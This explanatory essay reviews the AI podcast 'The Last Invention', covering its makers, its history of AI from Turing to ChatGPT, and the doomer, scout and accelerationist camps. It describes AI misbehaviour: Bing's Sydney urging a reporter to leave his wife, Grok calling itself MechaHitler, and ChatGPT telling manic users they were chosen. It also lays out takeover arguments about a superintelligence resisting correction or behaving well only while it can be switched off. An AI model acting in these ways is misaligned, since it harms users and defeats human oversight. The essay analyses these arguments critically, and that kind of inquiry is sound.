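# Gregory Warner and the podcast series The Last Invention

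## Gregory Warner, Andy Mills and the making of the series

*The Last Invention* is a documentary podcast about the attempt to build machines as capable as people, and then machines far more capable. Gregory Warner, a former foreign correspondent for the American public radio network NPR, hosts it. Andy Mills, who co-created the New York Times podcast *The Daily*, is the lead reporter. Longview, the outlet Mills runs with the producer Matthew Boll, released the eight original episodes in the fall of 2025 and has since added more to the same feed.

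In an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *AI's Most Dangerous Truth*, Warner recalled that news coverage of AI at the time dealt mostly with deepfakes and lost jobs. He and his colleagues wanted the series to introduce the general public to an older and stranger argument among the people who build and study AI, over whether the technology could end humanity or transform it for the better.

That argument relies on two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means an AI that can learn and do almost any mental task a capable person can. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it cannot also draft a lease or diagnose a rash. Definitions vary. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable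 than any person and, as the series uses the word, more capable than all of humanity working together. An AGI could take over someone's job, while people who fear superintelligence believe it could take control of the future away from humans. The podcast's title echoes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, since the machine could do the inventing from then on.

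### Warner's career before AI

Warner came to this subject late, from a very different kind of reporting. He started as a freelancer in conflict zones. According to *Gregory Warner*, a biography from his NPR years on the website of the Seattle station KUOW, he climbed mountains with smugglers in Pakistan for *This American Life*, went down illegal mineshafts in the Democratic Republic of Congo for the business program *Marketplace*, and carried an accordion across Afghanistan for *Radiolab* on the trail of a singer known as the "Afghan Elvis." He also reported from Russia.

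He then joined the staff of *Marketplace* as a senior reporter on the economics of American health care, a dry subject that he covered in unusual ways. He used puppets to show how online diagnosis affects the doctor-patient relationship, and he wrote a poem in the style of Dr. Seuss about health care hiring and the national debt. His musical piece on medical coding, the work of turning treatments into billing codes, won a Best News Feature award from the Third Coast International Audio Festival. This experience may help explain why a war reporter ended up explaining machine learning.

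NPR hired Warner in 2012 as its East Africa correspondent, based in Nairobi. Alabama Public Radio (2012) carried the announcement in July, and he was to start in December. He covered the region's economic growth, which was some of its fastest on record, and the rising threat of terrorism. He sometimes worked outside the region. In March 2014 he was reporting for NPR on Russia's annexation of Crimea, and WNYC's *Gregory Warner* lists him on air on March 18, discussing Vladimir Putin's approval of the draft treaty.

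In August 2017 he launched his own show, *Rough Translation*. He told the journalism institute Poynter (2017) that he had a love-hate relationship with the word "international" because to listeners it could "connote broccoli." So he began with something Americans already argued about, such as romance, misinformation or race, and looked for the same thing in a country where it worked differently. Early episodes covered flirting coaches in Berlin, fake news in Ukraine and racial injustice in Brazil.

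*Rough Translation* lasted six years. In March 2023 NPR moved to cut a tenth of its staff to close a budget gap of more than $30 million, and the show was among four podcasts it canceled, according to MPR News' *NPR cancels 4 podcasts amid major layoffs* (2023). NPR planned to let the current season finish, Anchorage Daily News' *NPR cancels 4 podcasts in biggest wave of layoffs in decades* (2023) reported, and stories from the show were still on the radio at the end of August. By then Warner had won a Peabody Award, one of the highest honors in American broadcasting, along with Edward R. Murrow, New York Festivals and Associated Press awards. *Rough Translation* had won the Overseas Press Club's Lowell Thomas Award and a Scripps Howard Award, according to Delaware Public Media's *Gregory Warner*, and the New York Times had named it one of the ten best podcasts of 2021.

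### Looking for the mistranslation

Warner brought his method from *Rough Translation* to *The Last Invention*. In a launch essay for Michigan Public (2017), he traced that method to an experience in Kabul, where he had worked up the courage to play his accordion. His interpreter, Najib Sharifi, asked in wonder how he knew Afghan music. Warner said they were just old songs his mother used to sing, and Sharifi then sang Dari words to the same melodies. Warner concluded that a universal language is rare, but that people do stumble on bridges between one country's experience and another's, and that even familiar things look new from such a bridge.

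Later Warner grew more interested in cases where an idea does not carry over from one culture to another. His example, in the Info-Tech interview, is "fail fast," the Silicon Valley advice to try things quickly and drop what does not work. For a series on work, *Rough Translation* looked at how people in other countries understood the slogan. Someone in Nigeria asked about failing slowly, since bureaucracy made everything take forever. Someone from Mexico City said that failure carried such a stigma that a person who had failed once would never want to show their face again. Both had picked up the slogan through the internet, but they lacked the conditions that make it sensible in California. Warner wanted to find out what people in Lagos and Mexico City did with the advice, rather than conclude that starting a business there is simply harder.

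Another episode dealt with a Portuguese law that fines employers for contacting staff after hours. Warner came to see the law, which looked enlightened from abroad, as a cynical piece of national advertising. He said the labor minister behind it had previously handled tourism and wanted to sell Portugal as the home of work-life balance, and that Portuguese workers felt their government had made the law for outsiders rather than for them. This is his reading of the minister's motives, given from memory, but it shows that he listens for phrases and policies that mean one thing to the people who export them and something else to the people who live with them.

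Warner calls this focus on mistranslation his life's work as a journalist. It applies fairly directly to AI, where the engineers and philosophers who argue about superintelligence have their own vocabulary and sense of what is normal. They can discuss the odds of human extinction casually, which sounds to most people either mad or like a sales pitch. A reporter who is used to asking what people mean, and why it makes sense to them, can help explain it.

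### Mills, Boll and Longview

Mills was a producer at *Radiolab* before he joined the New York Times, where he helped build the audio department, co-created *The Daily* and became director of new show development. He also made documentary series there, including *Rabbit Hole*, about how internet algorithms affect their users, and *Caliphate*, about the Islamic State.

Rukmini Callimachi, a Times correspondent, hosted the 2018 series *Caliphate*, which Mills reported and produced with her. Much of the series relied on the account of a Canadian man who said he had joined the Islamic State in Syria and killed people for it. In September 2020 the Canadian police charged him with perpetrating a hoax. That December, after an internal review, the Times said in an editors' note that it could not corroborate his account and that the series had fallen short of the paper's standards. It also returned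 the Peabody the series had won. Dean Baquet, then the executive editor, called it an institutional failing and not the fault of any one reporter. Mills's biography on Longview's website lists *Caliphate* among his credits but does not mention the editors' note.

His next major series, *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling* (2023), was about the fight over the novelist's views on sex and gender. Boll, a producer on the series, had been on the original team at the podcast company Gimlet, helped create *Crimetown*, and won a Peabody for his music on *Uncivil*. Megan Phelps-Roper, who hosted the Rowling series, is also in the production credits of *The Last Invention*.

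Longview presents itself as politically independent and aims to leave its audience with "better questions, rather than easy answers." According to its mission statement, understanding why and how people disagree is often worth more than picking a side. One can see why Warner fit in. But this approach has a limit, which shows up sooner with AI than with most subjects. When two cultures misread each other's apologies, neither has to be wrong, and hearing both out may settle the matter. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, however, is a question of fact. Some of the people in the series are badly mistaken about it, and giving each of them a fair hearing won't show the listener which ones.

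### Production and release

The team began reporting in March 2025, according to *Is this the last invention?*, a written version of the story that the political newsletter Tangle published in partnership with Longview. Mills and Boll had approached Tangle and shared their notes, rough cuts and internal discussions. The article praises the podcast warmly, but because of this arrangement it is not an independent review. It also describes the three camps around which the series is built: those who want to stop advanced AI, those who want to speed it up and those who want to prepare for it.

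Warner and Mills (2025) released the first episode of *The Last Invention* on October 2. The same day, Sam Harris, the author and podcaster, introduced it to his own listeners as episode 435 of his show. Harris's large audience made him a useful ally, but he was not neutral. He has warned publicly about superintelligence since at least 2016, and he is one of the people the series interviews. The remaining episodes came out weekly through November 20. The episodes on the three camps run a little under an hour each and carried two paid sponsors, neither of which develops AI: Ground News, a service for comparing news coverage, and FIRE, a free-speech organization.

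Harris billed the series as a joint investigation by Warner and Mills, and the credits list both men, with five colleagues, as having reported and produced it. Only Warner is credited as host. On air, he asks what an outsider would ask (what does that word mean, who are these people, do they really believe this?), and Mills answers from his reporting, with interview tape in between. This suits newcomers because they get each definition when they need it. The drawback is that much of the evidence comes through Mills, and Warner questions him as a colleague seeking an explanation rather than as an opponent.

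The planned run was eight episodes, but Longview kept going, and by April 16, 2026 the feed had reached number thirteen. Warner is not credited on the interviews with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the episode on skeptics, or the conversation with the man charged with trying to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Among the added episodes, he is credited only on number twelve, "Wetwear," which Longview first made for its other show, *Reflector*. For that episode he visited the lab of Hon Weng Chong, an Australian engineer who builds computers out of living human neurons. The later episodes are therefore mostly Mills's work and are not good evidence of Warner's opinions.

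### The tip that opens episode 1

The first episode begins with a conspiracy theory. Mills tells Warner about a tip from Mike Brock, a former technology executive, who alleged a plot to replace the US government with AI. In his account, the first phase was DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff.

Mills investigated Brock's claims and tells listeners that he could not confirm some of them and that others did not hold up. The plot to automate the civil service remains an allegation, and Mills does not ask listeners to believe it. He turns instead to a broader goal that leading AI companies state openly, which is to build machines able to do nearly all human work, in government and everywhere else. OpenAI's charter, for example, had been online for seven years by then.

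There is a decent case for starting this way. Many listeners already suspect that powerful people in technology are up to something, and the episode checks that suspicion before moving on to what the record supports. Mills also discloses what failed, which is to his credit given that his best-known failure came from a dramatic source whose story did not hold up. The opening also fits Warner's view of his job. He told Info-Tech that when other correspondents in Afghanistan complained that people at home had lost interest in the war, he thought "my job is to make you care" and looked for an angle that would do it.

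The objection to this order is that listeners remember an accusation better than its retraction. They hear about the plot first, as a story with villains, and get the qualifications afterward. The order also makes the real subject seem secret, although the companies advertise their goal and use it to raise money. Warner has said that he wanted to introduce the debate without simply frightening people, and a story about a secret plan to hand the government to machines is an odd opening for that purpose.

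On balance, the opening is honest but not quite fair. Mills doesn't mislead anyone who keeps listening, and the later argument about AI doesn't depend on Brock being right. But the episode could have begun with the public ambition, a stranger story that is also true.

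## The history of AI as the series tells it, from Turing to ChatGPT

After the tip about DOGE, Warner and Mills go back seventy-five years. In episodes 2 to 5, released between October 2 and October 23, 2025, they cover the history from the mathematician Alan Turing to the first months of ChatGPT, and set out to explain how people who feared superintelligence ended up building it. Most of this history is accurate, and where it is wrong, what actually happened is usually more complicated than the series' account.

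### Turing's test and Turing's warning

"The Signal" came out on the same day as the first episode. Its guests include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark, the economist Robin Hanson, the journalist Karen Hao and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. According to Longview's summary, Turing predicted in 1951 that machines might surpass human intelligence and "take control," and he created a test to alert people when machines were getting close. Decades of science fiction have since made the threat feel like a movie plot.

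Turing did make the prediction in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory." He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers." Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he said, people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he suggested that people might stay in charge by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled as a species.

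Turing published the test in 1950, before the lecture, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence," where he called it the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

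Turing's paper does not present the game as an alarm. He raises the fear that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and replies that people who feel this way need consolation more than an argument. The series reads the test as a warning signal, but it has not worked very well as one. For the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program side by side. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture well, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. If passing the test was the signal, it came early, because GPT-4.5 could not do most people's jobs.

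### The argument behind the title

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine," has a short argument at its center:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
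4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good added a condition, which the podcast's title leaves out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He did not dwell on this condition. He was an enthusiast at the time, and he opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Decades later, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that the word "survival" in that opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction."

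The argument can fail in several places. The first step only defines the machine and does not show that anyone can build it, though Good thought someone probably would before the year 2000. The second is true, but design is only part of the work. Better AI also takes chip factories, electricity and experiments that run for weeks, all of which even a brilliant designer has to wait for.

The third step depends on an unstated assumption about returns. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, a first gain of 10 points leads to gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If *r* is above one, each gain is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he had no estimate of *r*. His conclusion also changes meaning if the machine is not docile, because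 the machine might then be the last invention people get to make.

The loop has partly started, well before anyone has built a machine that meets Good's definition. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR (November 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems that had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up likely comes from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. It is still evidence that AI can speed up the making of better AI, which was pure speculation in 1965. It does not settle *r*, because a single doubling of the pace fits either a runaway process or a one-time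 boost from better tools. Whether the pace doubles again will be much more informative.

### The approach that nobody wanted

John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a few weeks. Warner and Mills trace back to that workshop a long quarrel between symbolists, who wanted to write human knowledge into the machine as rules, and connectionists, who wanted a network loosely modeled on the brain that would learn for itself. Mills calls the first approach the AI expert and the second the AI toddler. The toddler is close to Turing's 1950 idea of building a child's mind and then educating it.

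"Playing the Wrong Game," from October 9, 2025, follows the connectionists through decades of rejection. Its main guests are the connectionists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the poker champion Liv Boeree, the technology writer Jasmine Sun, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, and Hao. Hinton recalls a professor telling a gifted student that working with Hinton would end the student's career. Bengio's students worried that they would never get jobs. Meanwhile, IBM won acclaim for two machines that led to little outside their games: Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second, and Watson, which won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

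A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units that add up numbers from the layer before. Every connection between units has a strength, which is also just a number. To teach a network to recognize birds, engineers start with random strengths, feed in the pixels of a photograph and compare the network's answer with the correct label. At first the answer is useless. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward from the error, using calculus to find out how the error would change if each strength went up or down a little. The computer adjusts every strength slightly in the helpful direction:

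new strength = old strength − step size × slope of the error

If the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the strength falls by 0.02. The computer repeats this over many photographs. Nobody programs in a definition of a beak, but useful patterns form anyway. StarTalk, a science program that had Hinton as a guest, gives the example of a first layer that detects an edge, a second that detects a beak and a third that detects a bird's head. Everything the network has learned is stored in those strengths, which can number many millions, so its makers cannot simply read off the reason for an answer.

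In 2012 Hinton and two doctoral students entered ImageNet, a photo-labeling contest. Their program, AlexNet, mislabeled about 15 percent of the pictures, against about 26 percent for the runner-up. By then the internet supplied the pictures, and graphics chips made for video games supplied the computing power. Google soon hired all three men.

The episode gets the outline right but muddles the technical part. Mills compares a learning network to a hiker who only walks uphill and gets stuck on a small peak. He says that backpropagation let the network retrace its steps and find a higher one, but backpropagation only finds which way is up from where the hiker stands. Researchers separately discovered that large networks get stuck on bad peaks less often than critics had feared. They had not largely forgotten backpropagation, either, since Hinton says on the podcast *Machine Learning* that it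 came into widespread use in the mid-1980s.

Mills also describes AlexNet's rivals as expert systems that relied on hand-coded patterns. But in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the host Brooke Gladstone explains that contestants submitted models trained on millions of images. The rivals also learned from examples, but their designers had chosen which visual features to measure, while AlexNet learned its own. Even Watson had learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions how much weight to give different kinds of evidence. The two camps borrowed from each other more than the series suggests. The episode also never names Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, or Alex Krizhevsky, the student after whom AlexNet is named.

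### Founders who did not trust each other

"Speedrun," from October 16, has the boldest argument of the four. Its argument is that the people who warned most loudly about superintelligence ended up racing to build it, because each believed that only he could build it safely. Hao, Hagey, Sun, Bengio, Leahy and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose tell the story.

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. In 2012 the investor Peter Thiel introduced him to Elon Musk. In The Last Invention's *Speedrun* (2025), Thiel says Musk explained that he was making humanity an interplanetary species, and Hassabis answered that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars. Musk invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. Then a DeepMind program learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score, and Google bought the company in 2014, although Musk had tried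 to get it first.

Musk now warned everyone he could, including President Obama, and hosted dinners on how to stop Google. One guest was Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. Altman proposed a nonprofit lab that would build AGI as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI opened in December 2015, in a year that had begun with an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players of Go, a board game with more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe. AlphaGo had studied human games and then played against itself millions of times. In the second game, commentators thought its move 37 was a blunder until AlphaGo won.

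Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was headed for certain failure. They wanted a for-profit arm to pay for more computing power, and he wanted to control it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students from the ImageNet team and by then a leader of OpenAI, replied that they had set out to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and should not create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. After Musk left in 2018, Microsoft provided money and supercomputers instead.

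Dario Amodei, a researcher known for worrying about safety, then pushed OpenAI to train a model on 10,000 chips, when rich universities had a few dozen. As Roose and Sun relay his reasons, nobody can learn about the dangers of powerful systems by studying weak ones, the best model will end up everywhere, so the safest model also has to be the best, and if careful people hold back, careless ones will build it anyway. His argument depends on that last premise, which was probably true, but each company that acted on it made it truer for the next. In late 2020 Amodei left with several colleagues from the safety team and started Anthropic. Two years later OpenAI heard a rumor that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, and it rushed out its own with an older model. The highest bet inside the company was that 100,000 people would try ChatGPT over the first weekend, but a million signed up in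 five days.

Documents support much of this account. In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, Warner points to an email that Sutskever sent Musk in July 2017. Sutskever expressed both fear and the urge to win, writing that the world was "not prepared for the drastic changes in capability" and advising OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." Less than a week later, Musk asked a meeting of US governors to regulate AI.

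The episode opens with that speech, and Warner tells listeners that, not long afterward, Musk began accelerating toward the technology he feared. But Musk had already been funding OpenAI for a year and a half when he gave the speech. The correct order makes him look worse, because he was asking the governors to restrain a race he had already joined. Warner's written post gets the order right, but it has Musk telling the governors that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes," which he said at a festival in Texas the following March.

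The email about dictatorship was also addressed to Altman, and the series leaves out its second half, in which Sutskever asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The full email shows distrust on all sides, which undercuts the series' portrayal of Altman as the reasonable man between two zealots.

### What money explains

None of the four founders gave an interview for "Speedrun," and Mills says on air that Amodei had not yet accepted his request. The episode's account of their motives comes from old clips, emails and journalists. Two of those journalists, Hao and Hagey, had just published books on OpenAI, *Empire of AI* and *The Optimist*, and neither book is only a story about fear.

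Hagey portrays Altman above all as a dealmaker. On air she calls him "a once in a generation fundraising talent," and in her account OpenAI grows out of his connections and ambition as much as his worries. Hao is harsher, granting that OpenAI began with idealism but arguing that the mission of safe AGI became a way to gather talent, money and power. She compares the companies to colonial empires. Her evidence includes people the series leaves out, such as the Kenyan workers who read and labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter them from its products. Mills does cover the copyrighted books and articles used as training data without permission.

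"Speedrun" does cover the commercial motive. Hao describes the belief in Silicon Valley that the winner takes most of the market, and Roose says the official explanation for Amodei's exit, a difference of philosophy about safety, is incomplete because personal feuds also played a part. But "Speedrun" mostly presents money as something that later spoiled a noble plan. A different account fits the facts better, in which fear got the founders started and the cost of computing decided what kind of companies they built. A nonprofit could not pay for 10,000 chips, and once OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money, it owed Microsoft products regardless of what Altman believed about extinction.

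The episode leaves out the transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT and its rivals depend. Google researchers invented it in 2017 and published it for anyone to use, so OpenAI got the key part of its technology from the company it existed to counter. The episode also omits that Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI set one off anyway. Anthropic's decision is better evidence for the episode's thesis than much of what the episode includes, because it shows how little one company's restraint achieves when a rival can go first.

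### First contact

"Contact," from October 23, covers what happened next in four acts, with Hagey, Roose, Hinton and Bengio. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he wanted regulation. According to Longview's transcript, he agreed with nearly everything the senators proposed, and one of them asked whether he might run the regulator himself. Hagey explains that Altman had briefed many of them privately beforehand and that they were afraid of looking foolish. None of the broad rules he endorsed became law.

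The second act goes back to February 2023, when Roose spent two hours with a chatbot inside Microsoft's search engine Bing, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to be alive, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had prompted some of the melodrama by asking about its "shadow self" and its dark desires. But the chatbot also kept returning to love, unprompted, when he tried to change the subject. Microsoft could not tell him why, which alarmed him more than the conversation itself. He sees the episode as many people's first encounter with a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts against its makers' intentions. Mills traces the alignment problem to Good's 1965 paper, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated it more clearly in 1960, when he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put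 into a machine is the one they really want.

The third act is the best history in the series, though it takes up only part of one episode. Hinton had thought general intelligence was perhaps fifty years off. In early 2023, while still at Google, he decided that digital minds had an advantage no person could match. Many copies of one model can learn different things at the same time and then pool the changes in their connection strengths, sharing billions of bits at once. People pass on only a few bits a second in words. Mills goes too far when he extends this to sharing between one AI and another, because the method works for copies of the same network. Networks with different designs have to exchange text or data, much as people do.

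Bengio's reason is more personal. He had read early papers on AI safety years before but put their concerns aside, which he blames on motivated cognition, the habit of avoiding thoughts that would make one's own work look bad. ChatGPT and the thought of his children and grandchild changed his mind. He now wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Hinton proposes nearly the opposite, a superintelligence that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby and so would not want to rewrite itself to stop caring. Neither man can yet show that his plan would work. When Warner asks why the industry is building agents instead, Bengio says the answer is easy, because "you can make a lot of money." Mills objects that many technologists sincerely hope to free people from drudgery and scarcity. Bengio replies that they may be right,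 but that even a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity is worth avoiding.

In the last act Altman returns to the Senate in May 2025 to talk about beating China, and warns that regulation could go too far. The contrast with his 2023 hearing is effective but a little too neat. Eight days after that hearing, he had already said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, though he soon took this back. The episode also skips November 2023, when the structure that Sutskever had defended against Musk failed its real test. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman for not being consistently candid with it, then reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

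Mills concludes that the 2025 testimony helped build bipartisan support for letting the industry do whatever it thinks necessary to win, and that the United States is now "a nation of Accelerationists." Senators did talk that way at the hearing, but less than two months later they voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

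## The camps in the series and the case for existential risk

The eight episodes of 2025 present three camps in the debate over AI. Accelerationists want advanced AI as fast as possible because of its benefits. Doomers, a name many of them dislike, expect superintelligence to end humanity and want its development stopped. Scouts, Mills's own term, fear the same dangers but want society to prepare for advanced AI rather than ban it. Mills was still describing these three camps in Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* (2025), an interview from November 24, four days after the original run ended. Skeptics, who think the race to AGI is oversold or misdirected, got their own episode only on February 20, 2026. The three earlier camps all assumed that AGI is coming and will change everything, but they disagreed about what to do.

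### A common ancestry

In The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), Connor Leahy traces both doomers and accelerationists to the Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists that formed in the 1980s. Their name comes from "extropy," their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to fall apart. On their email list they discussed colonies on Mars, radically longer lives and freezing their heads for later revival. Its members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager who had dropped out of school, soon dominated the discussion.

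Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and co-founded the Singularity Institute to work toward it. Later he concluded that nobody knew how to control it. The episode illustrates his early views with a hopeful talk called "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", which it places around 2001 or 2002. He gave the talk at Stanford in 2006, when he was already writing about AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Leahy describes him suddenly realizing his mistake, but Yudkowsky was both hopeful and frightened for years.

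Leahy also overstates when he says all of today's talk about AGI and its risks comes from this one group. Turing, Wiener and Good had raised the danger decades earlier, and neural networks came out of universities. But the Extropians do help explain why people who now want opposite things share so many ideas and acquaintances.

The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025) traces that camp to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark invited both people who were building AI and people who were afraid of it. His invitation showed a photo of a man digging his car out of the snow next to one of the hotel beach. Hassabis, Sutskever, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all came. They talked for three days with no reporters present, and Musk promised $10 million for safety research. Tegmark says people who had thought each other crazy changed their minds over lunch and wine.

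He then reads a principle that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Warner says attendees signed it after the Puerto Rico conference, but it comes from a second conference, held at Asilomar, California, in 2017. By then OpenAI was competing with DeepMind, so some of the signers were already in the kind of race the principle was meant to prevent.

### From AGI to extinction

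Episodes 1 and 6 spread one argument for existential risk over several speakers. Here are its steps, each with the best objection to it:

1. An AGI could do AI research, so companies would put it to work on better AI. Chips and slow experiments would still limit the pace, but METR's findings at Anthropic make this step look fairly safe.
2. Automated research then produces superintelligence. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and the doubt about returns applies here.
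3. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Chimpanzees live or die according to whether people spare their forests. But chimpanzees did not design humans or test them before letting them out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people can limit what a capable system has access to.
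4. A superintelligence would not have to hate people to destroy them. Builders have nothing against ants, but they do not move a building site to save an anthill. Sam Harris made this comparison in a 2016 TED talk. The objection is that nobody trained the builders to help ants, whereas companies do train AI to help people, and a machine that cared about humanity even slightly could spare it at little cost.
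5. People get one chance to align a superintelligence, because one with the wrong goals would resist correction. Against this, companies release a long series of models, each somewhat stronger, and can learn from each one's failures.

The argument depends mostly on its last two steps, because a superintelligence that shared people's goals would be far less frightening. Leahy and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, doubt that anyone can instill such goals reliably. Nobody can read a model's goals from its connection strengths, so its makers have to judge it largely by its behavior, which can surprise them. When Musk's company xAI tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke" in 2025, Grok began calling itself MechaHitler.

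Soares has a better example of how a model can describe the right conduct and still not follow it. If someone asks ChatGPT how to treat a manic person with a grand new theory of physics, it answers that the person should get some sleep. Yet in long conversations with such people, it has told some of them that they were the chosen one and that a conspiracy was suppressing their ideas.

Soares compares training with evolution to explain how this might get worse. Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes, so a visiting alien might have expected their descendants to fight over places at sperm banks. Instead, people invented birth control and junk food. They had acquired tastes that once led to children and good nutrition, and they kept those tastes after technology let them satisfy them without either. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire a taste for certain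 human responses, then alter people to get those responses once it had the power. The comparison is suggestive, but engineers, unlike natural selection, can test for bad tastes and train again.

Whether that is enough depends on whether lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. If a model behaves well only because its makers can still switch it off, good test results prove little about how it will behave once they can't. If good behavior does carry over, developers will have had many tries before the "one chance". Nobody has shown which is true. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not justify the certainty in the book's title.

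If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 77 percent. Either figure would alarm most people, so the doomers do not need certainty to make their point. But Soares stretches Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really badly" when, a sentence later, he talks about a 25 percent chance of killing everybody, which is a narrower claim.

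### Stop, prepare or hurry

Leahy and Yudkowsky want superintelligence made illegal. Leahy compares building it to making explosives in the backyard, and he expects American companies to obey because "nerds are cowards." He says the Chinese government could stop its own companies too, which leaves a hard disarmament problem like the one Washington and Moscow faced with nuclear weapons. The treaty proposed in the episode would still allow self-driving cars, medical research and today's ChatGPT. The US would also track AI chips and develop the means to sabotage projects that broke the ban.

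The doomers do not all want the same ban. In a clip on The Last Invention, campaigners demand a permanent ban on both AGI and superintelligence. The interviews with Leahy and Soares leave more room for eventually building superintelligence. One passage compares it to a revolver in which some of the bullets "shoot Utopia," and the advice is to remove the lead bullets before anyone pulls the trigger.

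Among the scouts, Hinton, Liv Boeree, William MacAskill and Harris want powerful models to be tested, whistleblowers to be protected, states to cooperate, and the public to know what is coming. MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, thinks that never building superintelligence would be very bad and that a delay of years or decades would do too much harm. He says about 100 million people die each year, many for lack of medical knowledge. The true number is closer to 60 million, but his point still holds.

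MacAskill's most original worry is that obedient AI could help one person seize power. He argues that ordinary people have had political power partly because rulers needed their work, and that AGI would end that need. A president who orders a coup today has to fear that soldiers will refuse, but an army of robots trained to be loyal to one person would not refuse. Solving the problem that worries the doomers, how to control AI, could therefore increase the risk of a coup.

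Boeree, the poker champion from episode 3, blames what she calls Moloch, after a god to whom Canaanites supposedly sacrificed children for military power. She means any competition in which everyone gives up something they value because their rivals will. She says lab leaders she knows would like to test longer but fear losing their best engineers. She proposes diplomacy with China, and points out that the world dismantled most of the more than 60,000 nuclear weapons it had in the 1980s. But inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can judge what a data center is training. The biggest gap in the scouts' position is that neither she nor MacAskill says what evidence would convince them that society was unready and that the work should stop.

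The episode *The Accelerationists* (2025) begins at a United Nations conference in Geneva, where a robot insect designed to inspect tomato plants lands on Warner's palm. Mills then describes a mixed camp. Some lab leaders fear AGI but believe they must build it before someone worse does. Investors such as Marc Andreessen think the risks are exaggerated. Alex Williams, an academic on the socialist left, wants machines to free people from dangerous and meaningless jobs.

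Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, dislikes the label but makes the camp's best argument. He treats existential risk as a portfolio. AI adds a danger, but it could also help prevent pandemics, asteroid strikes and nuclear war, so building it makes humanity safer if

risk that AI removes > risk that AI adds

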